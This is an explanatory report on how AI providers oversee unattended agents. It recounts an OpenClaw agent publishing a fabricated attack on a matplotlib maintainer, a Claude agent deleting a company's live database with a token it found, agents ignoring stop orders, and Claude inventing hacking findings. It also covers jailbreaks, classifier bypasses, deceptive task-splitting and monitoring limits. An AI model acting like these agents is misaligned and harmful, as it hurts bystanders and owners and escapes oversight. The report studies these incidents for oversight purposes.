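In the month after the cut-off, Claude models still accounted for about 23% of the tokens used by the top 20 models, so some people were willing to pay for Claude by the token. By December, no Claude model was in the top ten. Eight of the ten came from Chinese companies, and OpenAI's only entry, GPT-6 Luna, was tenth.

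The data can't show that the cut-off drove people from Claude to Chinese models. Chinese open-weight models already led OpenRouter's overall rankings in February, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). Codesota's *One year of weekly token data* (2026) found that Anthropic's share of all tokens on OpenRouter fell from about 25% to about 12% in the year to mid-April, and attributed the wider shift to price.

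OpenRouter also handles only 1–2% of the world's model usage, and its customers lean toward open models. Its figures exclude people who use OpenClaw with a ChatGPT or Claude subscription. This matters especially for December, because Claude users could use their subscriptions again by then and had little reason to pay OpenRouter by the token.

The data shows no sign of a lasting decline in OpenClaw use. The top 20 models handled about 7.8 trillion OpenClaw tokens in the month to early May, and OpenRouter's December page gives a total of 10.5 trillion. These totals aren't strictly comparable, and some of the traffic may have come from people who previously used subscriptions.

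Higher prices probably made some people run their agents less, at least for a while. Someone paying $50 a day has a good reason to turn off an agent that isn't doing much. But the price affected careful and careless users alike, and anyone who didn't want to pay could keep OpenClaw and switch to another model. The cut-off therefore seems to have shifted unattended use to other models more than it reduced it.

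Some users may have ended up less safe. Someone who replaced Claude with a cheaper model may have lost much of the resistance to prompt injection that Claude models showed in Trajectory Labs' test, while the agent still had the same access to their email and files.

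## Harm from unattended agents that no provider stopped

Two months before Anthropic began charging extra for OpenClaw, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer and kept working for days. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's live database in nine seconds without asking anyone. Nobody has reported that a model provider intervened in either case. Providers had days to stop the OpenClaw agent, but its operator had spread it over several of them. The database deletion happened too quickly for a ban to prevent it.

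### The attack on a matplotlib volunteer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. By early 2026, coding agents were submitting so many poor contributions that the project required a human to take part in any new code and show that they understood it. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is the first of four posts in which Shambaugh describes what happened when he turned away an agent called MJ Rathbun.

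According to Longterm Wiki, the agent submitted a change on February 10 with a claimed 36% speedup for one operation. Shambaugh closed the request because the task was meant for people. He says he wrote it up as practice for new programmers, which took longer than making the change himself would have.

Within about 40 minutes, the agent had published a 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom". It had researched his past contributions and searched the web for personal information, and it presented some invented details as fact. It linked to the post from the matplotlib discussion on GitHub. The agent later apologized, but Willison (2026) noted that it was still submitting code to other projects and blogging about that work.

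Shambaugh later used GitHub records to reconstruct the agent's schedule. The Shamblog reports that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. It then stayed active for at least another 51 hours.

The post persuaded some readers. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the story with quotes that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him, and later withdrew it.

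### The operator's account

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack and called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The Shamblog quotes their description of how little they supervised it. They told the agent to find bugs, fix them, blog about its work and set its own reminders to check for replies. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". They said they hadn't ordered the attack or read it before it was published. After the agent reported the backlash, they told it to act more professionally.

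As a precaution, the operator ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so the agent couldn't leak the operator's personal data. But it still had a GitHub account and a public blog, which were enough for it to harm a stranger. A sandbox doesn't protect people outside it if the agent can publish freely.

The file that defined the agent's personality described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, since it contained none of the tricks people normally use to get around a model's safeguards. OpenClaw agents can edit this file themselves, and the operator didn't know when some of the more combative lines had appeared.

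It's uncertain whether the agent acted alone. Willison thought it plausible, but pointed out that someone can easily prompt an agent to behave this way while staying in full control. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. If the operator ordered it, the post was deliberate harassment rather than reckless use. Leaving the agent running for six days afterwards looks bad for the operator whether or not they ordered the post.

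### What the model providers did, and what they could see

Shambaugh doesn't mention any action by a model provider in his posts. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and by the time of his fourth post its GitHub account was no longer active. He had also asked GitHub to keep the account online as a record.

The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no company saw everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh doesn't name the models, so it isn't clear which providers' usage policies applied. Only matplotlib had a rule that plainly required human supervision, and a volunteer had to enforce it.

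Shambaugh argued that no central actor could shut down agents like this one, because they run on free software on personal computers and use a mix of commercial and open models. That is true of OpenClaw itself, but the provider of any closed model the agent used could have refused its requests. The operator was already switching between providers and could have moved to another after a refusal.

Some bystanders seem to have used a provider's control to try to stop the agent. Commenters on Shambaugh's third post reported that people had filled the agent's GitHub pages with a phrase that makes Claude refuse to continue. This could have stopped the agent only while it was running on Claude. The commenters thought the phrase also explained why Shambaugh's attempts to have chatbots research the incident kept failing.

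How much each company could see depends on how the harness handles a switch. Nobody has published the agent's requests, but suppose it had used a different provider for each stage of the attack:

| Stage | Provider | What the request might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the rejection | A | The personality file, the code and Shambaugh's comment |
| Researching him | B | A search for a named programmer's past contributions |
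| Writing and publishing | C | Notes about him, and a command that uploads a blog post |

If all of this happened in one conversation, provider C would have received most of it, because a harness normally resends what came before. But according to its personality file, MJ Rathbun would "wake up fresh" each session, with files as its only memory. In a new session, provider C might have received only some notes and a request for a critical blog post, which people often ask for.

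Even from the complete conversation, a provider couldn't have told whether the operator would read the post before it appeared. The best clue might have been the operator's own messages. Whichever provider received "you respond, dont ask me" could have taken it as fairly direct evidence that nobody was supervising the agent, if it had been looking.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. On April 25, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, described the loss of its data in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The harness was Cursor, a coding tool from another company, and the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it happened like this:

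1. The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing.
2. Some credentials didn't match. The agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, and didn't know that it could also delete live data.
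4. It sent Railway a single command, and Railway deleted the volume without asking for confirmation.

The volume held both the live database and the backups. Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. The most recent copy that Crane could recover himself was three months old. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

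Some details of this story come from the agent's own explanation, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises treating them skeptically. A model asked to explain a mistake may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the mistake. The deletion itself is not in doubt, because Railway published the same command in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

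Crane blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors, while TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* put more emphasis on PocketOS, which had let the agent work with production-level access. Both have a point, since PocketOS left a powerful token where the agent could find it, and a token made for managing domains shouldn't have been able to erase a database.

Railway recovered the data and made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, according to daily.dev's summary of Railway's post. Deletions made on its website were already reversible for that long, but those an agent made through the API had been immediate. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* found no similar statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

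The 48-hour delay protects Railway's customers whichever model they use, including one running from downloaded weights. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of defense, placed where the harm would occur instead of inside the model.

### Why a ban wouldn't have saved the database

Crane notified Railway's chief executive within 10 minutes, but the data had been gone for almost all of that time. Anthropic could have prevented the loss by closing an account only if it had detected the problem and acted within nine seconds.

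It's also unclear whose account Anthropic would have closed. Customers typically reach Claude in Cursor through Cursor's own arrangement with Anthropic. If PocketOS did, Anthropic's direct customer was Cursor, and closing that account would have cut off Cursor's other Claude users. A ban also wouldn't have made much sense as a punishment, since Crane hadn't asked the agent to delete anything.

A server-side safeguard would have had a better chance, because the model proposed the command on Anthropic's servers before Cursor ran it. The request probably contained two warning signs: a command to delete a storage volume, and a token from a file unrelated to the task. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and numbers, so the command alone wouldn't have shown whether the volume held live or test data. The safeguard would have had to block the deletion on suspicion, and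 doing this routinely would sometimes block harmless cleanup too.

A month earlier, Anthropic had launched a classifier in Claude Code's auto mode that makes this kind of judgment. It might well have stopped the command, but PocketOS was using Cursor rather than Claude Code.

Similar accidents have happened since. In July, Claude Opus 5 confused a live database with a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026), in the Russian report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The title quotes the model's admission. Backups saved only part of the data. In September, Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*.

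Even an owner who is watching may be too slow to stop an agent. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, then saw it delete large numbers of messages from her inbox. She ordered it to stop from her phone, but it kept going until she ran to the computer that hosted it. To prevent the deletions, a provider would have had to notice the problem sooner than she did, with less information about what she wanted.

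### What Anthropic can measure

On February 18, 2026, a week after the attack on Shambaugh, Anthropic published its study of agent autonomy, which combined whole Claude Code sessions with single actions from its public API. The sessions came mostly from people writing software, while the API actions came from thousands of customers with many kinds of agents.

Claude Code users gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full auto-approval, where the user approves nothing by hand. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Part of this rise may come from users changing a default they disliked, since Claude Code still started in manual mode at the time.

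The median turn, the time between Claude starting work and stopping, lasted about 45 seconds. In early January, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes, though that threshold had been under 25 minutes a few months before. A provider that looked for reckless use by flagging the longest turns could easily miss an agent like MJ Rathbun. Its operator had it check for replies on a schedule, so its 59 hours probably consisted of many short runs.

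In the API sample, 73% of actions appeared to have some human involvement, and about 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible.

But 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 actions. These averages don't show how many of the irreversible actions came from agents with no safeguard, which would be the most useful number for judging recklessness. Human involvement fell as tasks became harder, from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex.

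### Why the API figures may be wrong

Anthropic can't link API requests into sessions because it knows little about how its customers build their agents. A harness may start a new conversation or split a job among several agents, and nothing reliably shows that the resulting requests belong together. Anthropic therefore can't tell how long an API customer's agent has been running or when anyone last checked on it.

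The labels for single actions may also be wrong, and Anthropic's privacy rules prevented its staff from reading the underlying data to check them all. The classifier overestimates human involvement, partly because a conversation may contain text from a person who isn't directing the agent, such as a customer's message that the agent has to moderate. The 80%, like the 73%, is therefore an upper bound.

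A classifier might have made this error with MJ Rathbun's messages, recording a human in the loop because the operator was chatting with the agent, even though the operator was telling the agent not to consult them.

Anthropic sampled individual actions, so a coding job with hundreds of file edits counts far more than an agent that sends one disastrous email. It also grouped similar actions to find the riskiest uses, and left out groups with too few customers. This protects privacy but makes an unusual and dangerous agent especially likely to be missing from the results.

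### Do fewer approvals mean less oversight?

Experienced Claude Code users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, the rise in auto-approval partly reflects a different style of supervision. Losing the approvals may not matter much either, because the people in Anthropic's later tester study stopped so few dangerous commands.

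The interruptions are less reassuring because stopping a dangerous action isn't among the common reasons Anthropic lists for them, although some may have prevented damage. In 32% of cases, people were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, people already had enough help to continue alone. The figures also describe groups of users, so the people who turned off approvals may not be the ones who interrupted. Even experienced users let about 91% of turns finish without interrupting.

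Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. 11% of these stops were to get approval before acting. This can help people who aren't watching closely, but only if the model detects its own uncertainty, and the agent at PocketOS guessed instead of asking.

Anthropic concluded that it was too early to require particular forms of oversight, and that making people approve every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It suggested asking instead whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. Crane was not in that position, because nobody can read and cancel a command that takes effect within seconds. MJ Rathbun's operator received the agent's reports and could have switched it off at any time, but left it running for six days.

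## Account bans and the detection of autonomous cyberattacks

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times as many as in the previous six months. But the company doesn't say how many of those bans involved agents, or how many involved careless use of them. The cases that Anthropic and OpenAI have described publicly mostly involve spies, criminals and propagandists, and in several of them the damage occurred before the ban.

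### From detection to appeal

Anthropic's Safeguards team runs automated systems that look for violations, and its Threat Intelligence investigators study serious cases. Some leads come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic that Anthropic identified after a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner.

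A user may get a warning before a ban. According to Anthropic's help page on appeals, the company warns people when it believes their prompts break its usage policy. For API customers, the warnings depend on how much violating activity Anthropic finds across the whole account, so an agent that makes thousands of ordinary requests and a single disastrous one might never trigger a warning.

Anthropic can also suspend or close an account. Its help page lists three reasons for bans: repeated violations of the usage policy, signing up from an unsupported location, and breaking the terms of service. If the company notices unusual activity in an organization, it can put the whole organization on hold, which also affects members whose own accounts are in good standing.

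Users banned by Anthropic can log in to fill out an appeal form, and its Safeguards team may then investigate further. They can usually export their data, though Anthropic may restrict this depending on the violation. The company says its replies are taking longer than normal.

The help page doesn't mention an identity check for flagged accounts. Anthropic does have a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals, whose work can look much like an attack. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) explains that Anthropic's most capable models block clearly prohibited requests, such as developing ransomware. The company sends riskier work that both attackers and defenders do through the program, so that defenders can continue.

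Identity checks can help an honest customer whose work looks suspicious, but determined offenders may get around them. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to verify their Claude accounts, and one criminal group used automation to pass identity verification at exchanges and online marketplaces. Identity checks also wouldn't do much to prevent carelessness, because a hobbyist who leaves an agent running overnight has no reason to hide who she is.

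### What the ban totals show

Every six months, Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it has banned. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans for the second half of 2024. The number fell to 690,000 in the August 2025 update and rose to 1.45 million in the January 2026 update. Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals as a share of appeals |
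|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Anthropic doesn't break these totals down by reason, so they don't show how many people it banned for running agents carelessly. A ban for using Claude responsibly from an unsupported country counts the same as a ban for using it to break into a bank.

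The periods may not be fully comparable either. In its first two updates, Anthropic described enforcing only its usage policy. Since January 2026, it has also listed its consumer terms, commercial terms and rules on supported regions. It doesn't say whether it changed what it counts or only how it describes the count.

The totals also count accounts rather than people. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to run a fake news operation. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers as training data for their own models. Those accounts would make up only about 0.03% of the bans in early 2026, so they don't explain the jump, and neither does Anthropic's update.

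### How many bans were mistakes?

The 42,000 reversals are probably the best available evidence of harm to legitimate customers. They make up only 0.4% of the bans in that period, but many people who lose an account unfairly may never appeal. If the 11% success rate for appeals applied to all 11.4 million bans, Anthropic would have wrongly banned about 1.2 million accounts.

That is almost certainly too high, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Someone who has created hundreds of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. The true number of mistakes is probably between 42,000 and 1.2 million, and likely much closer to the lower end. This range is rough because Anthropic may have restored some accounts that it hadn't banned by mistake, and some appeals may still have been pending.

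The change over time is more worrying, because reversals rose about 25-fold from the previous half-year while bans rose about eightfold. The share of bans that people appealed stayed at around 3.5%, so reversals outpaced bans because a larger share of appeals succeeded. Anthropic may have become less accurate as it banned more accounts, or more generous in reviewing appeals, and the published numbers fit both explanations.

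A mistaken ban can be expensive for a customer who depends on an agent at work, even if Anthropic later reverses it. The Google subscribers who lost access to Antigravity for using OpenClaw waited about two weeks to get it back.

### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign in which Claude Code did most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

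Anthropic estimates from the number and pace of the requests that the model carried out 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. At the peak there were thousands of requests, often several per second, which no human hacker could match. Anthropic first reported thousands per second, then corrected this the next day.

People still made the most important decisions. They chose the targets, approved the step from exploring a system to breaking into it, and decided which stolen data to keep. Anthropic's shorter summary puts the number of critical human decisions at perhaps four to six per hacking campaign. In one example, Claude worked on a victim's database for 2 to 6 hours, and the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

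The spies therefore supervised their agent more closely than MJ Rathbun's operator did, at least before its most serious actions. They also had reason to check its work, because Claude sometimes invented findings or claimed to have passwords that didn't work.

The operators had lied to Claude about the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate on its own, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example. Anthropic could look at more than a single request, and it says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

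Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, and banned accounts as it identified them. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign started, so it's unclear how long the group operated before anyone noticed, but it was long enough for several break-ins to succeed.

The bans couldn't undo those break-ins. Anthropic found evidence that the group had passed its access to the breached networks to other teams, who might not have needed Claude to continue. The company also worked with the authorities and notified affected organizations, which may have helped those unaware of the intruders more than the bans did.

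It would be much harder to detect the hobbyist's agent in the same way:

| | Espionage campaign | Hobbyist's overnight agent |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | Often several requests per second at the peak | Probably a few requests at a time, with long gaps |
| Content of the requests | Breaking into other people's systems | Email, purchases and code |
| Human decisions | About four to six per campaign | None until morning |
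| Rule broken | The ban on cyberattacks | Possibly none |

She supervises her agent less than the spies did, but her use otherwise looks ordinary. After the campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Neither measure is meant to find an agent that is unsupervised but isn't carrying out an attack.

### A review of 832 banned accounts

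The espionage group was unusual, but many other people also used Claude for hacking. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67%) had used AI to write malware, and 54 (6.5%) had used it to move deeper into networks they had already broken into. Guru and colleagues add that 80% had misused Claude Code.

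Anthropic chose these accounts because it knew enough about their activity to classify it in detail, so the 67% applies to well-documented attackers rather than to a random sample of banned users. The accounts are also a tiny fraction of Anthropic's total bans, which exceeded 2 million in 2025 alone.

Anthropic gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Attackers seem to have used AI more for work inside their victims' systems, though Guru and colleagues note that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

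The espionage group received the maximum score of 100, even though it had used 30 recognized hacking techniques and dozens of medium-risk accounts had each used about as many. It stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human input. Anthropic is developing ways to detect this pattern, including long chains of autonomous actions by an agent.

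This is the closest any of these detection efforts comes to targeting unattended agents. But an ordinary overnight coding job also produces a long chain of autonomous actions, so Anthropic would have to combine this signal with evidence of an attack to avoid flagging many customers who are using Claude Code as intended.

The scoring method adds up separate ratings for the user's profile, the model's contribution and the potential impact, so an account can receive a significant score even if the user meant no harm. Guru and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an inexperienced person experimenting with a coding agent who accidentally creates an attack that can spread from computer to computer. They think Anthropic should notice such a case so that it can add safeguards, but they don't say that it should ban the person.

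The same logic could apply to an agent about to erase a company's live database, but Anthropic uses the score to study hacking and hasn't described a similar one for accidental damage.

### Offenders who come back

Closing an account may not stop the person behind it. Anthropic writes in its September 2026 report that it expects the Bangladeshi fake news operator to try again with new accounts and has built detection for that person's habits. People in countries where Anthropic offers no service also sign up through virtual private networks, which hide their location.

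Some attackers don't need their own accounts because they use stolen API keys. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks using keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The attacker used stolen keys for a month and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Separately, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

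An attacker's requests made with a stolen key look like the owner's. If Anthropic bans the account, the owner loses access to Claude, and an attacker with more stolen keys can switch to the next one. The owner's carelessness may have helped the attacker, since many of these keys came from public code, apps and websites where customers had left them exposed. In such cases, canceling the key would make more sense than banning the customer.

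The speed of attacks is also a problem. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers took about three hours to turn a single stolen login token into full control of a victim's cloud systems.

Propaganda takes longer than a cyberattack to do damage, which gives providers more time to act. Anthropic removed an account belonging to a French advertising agency that was using Claude to write for about 70 fake news sites. The network had already published at least 8,913 articles, but hardly anyone seemed to be reading them.

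### OpenAI's reports

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives the number of government requests for data and of child safety reports (126,597) for the first half of 2026, but not the overall number of bans, appeals or reversals. Anthropic's 11% reversal rate therefore can't be compared with a figure for OpenAI.

OpenAI's threat reports describe selected cases. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. A network can include many accounts, so this count can't be compared with Anthropic's totals either.

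The October report has clear examples of people returning or using several models:

- OpenAI had exposed a Russian propaganda operation called "Stop News" in October 2024. The operators came back with new ChatGPT activity, and OpenAI banned them again. By then they were also using other companies' AI tools to make videos.
- Chinese-language users who wanted help with phishing and malware asked ChatGPT how they could automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether they went ahead.
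- OpenAI linked one operation it had disrupted in 2024 to an actor that Anthropic later found using Claude. It made the connection because Anthropic had published its findings.

OpenAI's hacking cases also involved less autonomy than Anthropic's espionage case. In the Russian-language malware case, for example, people asked ChatGPT for pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI's models didn't run the resulting tools. Many of the requests could have come from an ordinary programmer. OpenAI says it therefore looks for patterns of behavior instead of judging single exchanges.

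OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) shows that a refusal may achieve little by itself. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the politician who became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT.

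OpenAI eventually banned the account. The user's reports described a much larger operation that had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake social media accounts, and that also ran the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen on its own computers. The ban couldn't stop it from using those models. OpenAI learned about that use only because one participant also used ChatGPT for editing.

Chinese operators sometimes use closed models instead of open-weight ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups that used ChatGPT through virtual private networks, even though OpenAI doesn't offer the service in China. OpenAI says it can't determine why they chose an American model. As long as some offenders use closed models, the providers have a chance of catching them.

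OpenAI has continued to ban such groups. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 the company closed accounts belonging to scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October, describes two more propaganda operations, one Russian and one Iranian.

### What Google can see from the victim's side

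Google describes its bans only in general terms. When it announced its February 2026 threat report, Google (2026) said it had disabled accounts associated with malicious activity. In May, it listed disabling accounts alongside classifiers and protections within Gemini, its AI model. Google did not say in either description how many accounts it disabled or how many owners successfully appealed.

But Google owns Mandiant, a security business that helps organizations respond to attacks. Google can therefore learn about some attackers from their victims, even if the attackers never had a Gemini account. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly lack this source of information. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Mandiant's investigations, and its newest edition, *From Prompting to Autonomy*, covers the misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools.

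In May, Google also announced that it had found an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, and that it believed the attacker had used AI to develop the exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks that discovering it may have prevented this. Like Railway's delay on deletions, this kind of defense can work against someone running downloaded weights, but only if somebody notices the attack or the preparations for it.

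### Would bans work against careless users?

Bans give closed models an advantage over open-weight models in dealing with deliberate misuse. If the espionage group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, no provider would have seen its requests, used them to warn its victims, or closed its accounts. The bans at least forced the group to find new accounts or another model. Offenders often return, but returning takes time and money.

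Reckless users are harder to handle with bans because there are probably many of them and they look like ordinary users. Suppose a provider has 10 million customers, 1% of whom run agents recklessly, and its detector catches 90% of the reckless users while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. The detector would flag 90,000 reckless customers and 99,000 careful ones, so banning everyone flagged would hurt more careful customers than reckless ones.

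The difficulty is real even though the numbers are invented. Investigators can spend days on one spy ring but not on each of 189,000 customers, especially when much of the evidence is on the customers' own computers.

A warning would be a better response than suspension, since a careful user could ignore it. Claude Code could, for example, warn someone who repeatedly uses bypass mode outside a sandbox, and Anthropic could suspend only people whose agents keep harming others. Some users would ignore the warning, as many already ignore permission prompts, but it would appear much less often than those prompts.

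Anthropic's existing warnings are only for suspected violations of its usage policy, though, so they wouldn't reach the hobbyist.

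## The suspension and return of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A closed provider can ban individual customers, and it can also withdraw a model from everyone at once. Anthropic did this on June 12, 2026, when it switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within hours of receiving an order from the US government. Fable 5 returned on July 1. The government feared that hostile actors would get around the models' safeguards, and its reported concerns did not include people leaving agents unsupervised.

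### From release to return

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners |
| June 12 | The government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic disabled both for everyone |
| June 26 | The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some US organizations |
| June 30 | The government lifted the controls |
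| July 1 | Fable 5 returned worldwide |

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. The order relied on export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may supply to foreigners. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department. It covered foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, as Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) notes.

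Anthropic cut off its American customers too because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Kahn's article on the shutdown appeared at 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

Anthropic already refuses service in some countries, but that rule depends on where people are, not their citizenship, so it treats a French citizen living in Ohio like any other customer there. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality. Without one, another order like this would probably cut off everybody again.

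The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had used this technique to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the technique. Mythos 5 came back first, for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

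### One model at two levels of access

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has its cybersecurity safeguards lifted and is for organizations that Anthropic has vetted.

The arrangement grew out of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to give an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a few organizations that secure critical software. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company wanted defenders to fix their software before attackers had anything similar, but it also wanted to sell the model's other abilities to everyone else.

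Anthropic can adjust the safeguards for each group of customers. At launch, it planned a version for selected biology researchers with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity safeguards kept. This resembles Shevlane's keycard that opens only certain rooms, and it likewise depends on Anthropic keeping the weights private.

Anthropic also began retaining data for 30 days from all use of models in this class, including by business customers, to detect attacks spread over many requests. These records might also help it recognize an agent that has been running for days without supervision, but the only uses Anthropic describes are defending against attacks and reducing false alarms.

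### How the classifiers work

Fable 5's classifiers screen requests and outputs for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead of Fable 5, and the user receives a notice.

Some cybersecurity requests are clearly harmful, such as asking for a chain of exploits to break into a system. Others are ambiguous, because attackers and defenders both look for vulnerabilities. A classifier set to block only these two kinds would miss some of them, so Anthropic sets its classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

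The drawback is that the classifiers block more harmless requests. Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It didn't say how many of those sessions were harmless, but it acknowledged to Fortune (2026) that some would be. The rate also varied widely between users. Anthropic initially sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, so a chemist would have been affected far more often than someone who writes advertisements.

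Passing a request to another model is gentler than refusing it, and it lets an unattended agent keep working because nobody has to deal with a block. If the hobbyist's agent triggered the cybersecurity classifier while debugging her code overnight, Opus 4.8 would presumably take over that request. The classifiers would be unlikely to trigger if the agent tried to delete her photos, because an ordinary deletion doesn't belong to any of the three areas.

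People can sometimes trick a classifier with an unusual prompt, which is known as a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds:

| Jailbreak | What gets through | How serious Anthropic considers it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Requests inside the safety margin, and sometimes ambiguous ones | Very unlikely to cause harm |
| Narrow harmful | One specific harmful behavior | Typically low to moderate |
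| Universal | A wide range of harmful behaviors | Most concerning |

A larger margin gives Anthropic some room for error, since a jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may only reach harmless requests. Anthropic categorizes the Amazon finding as minor.

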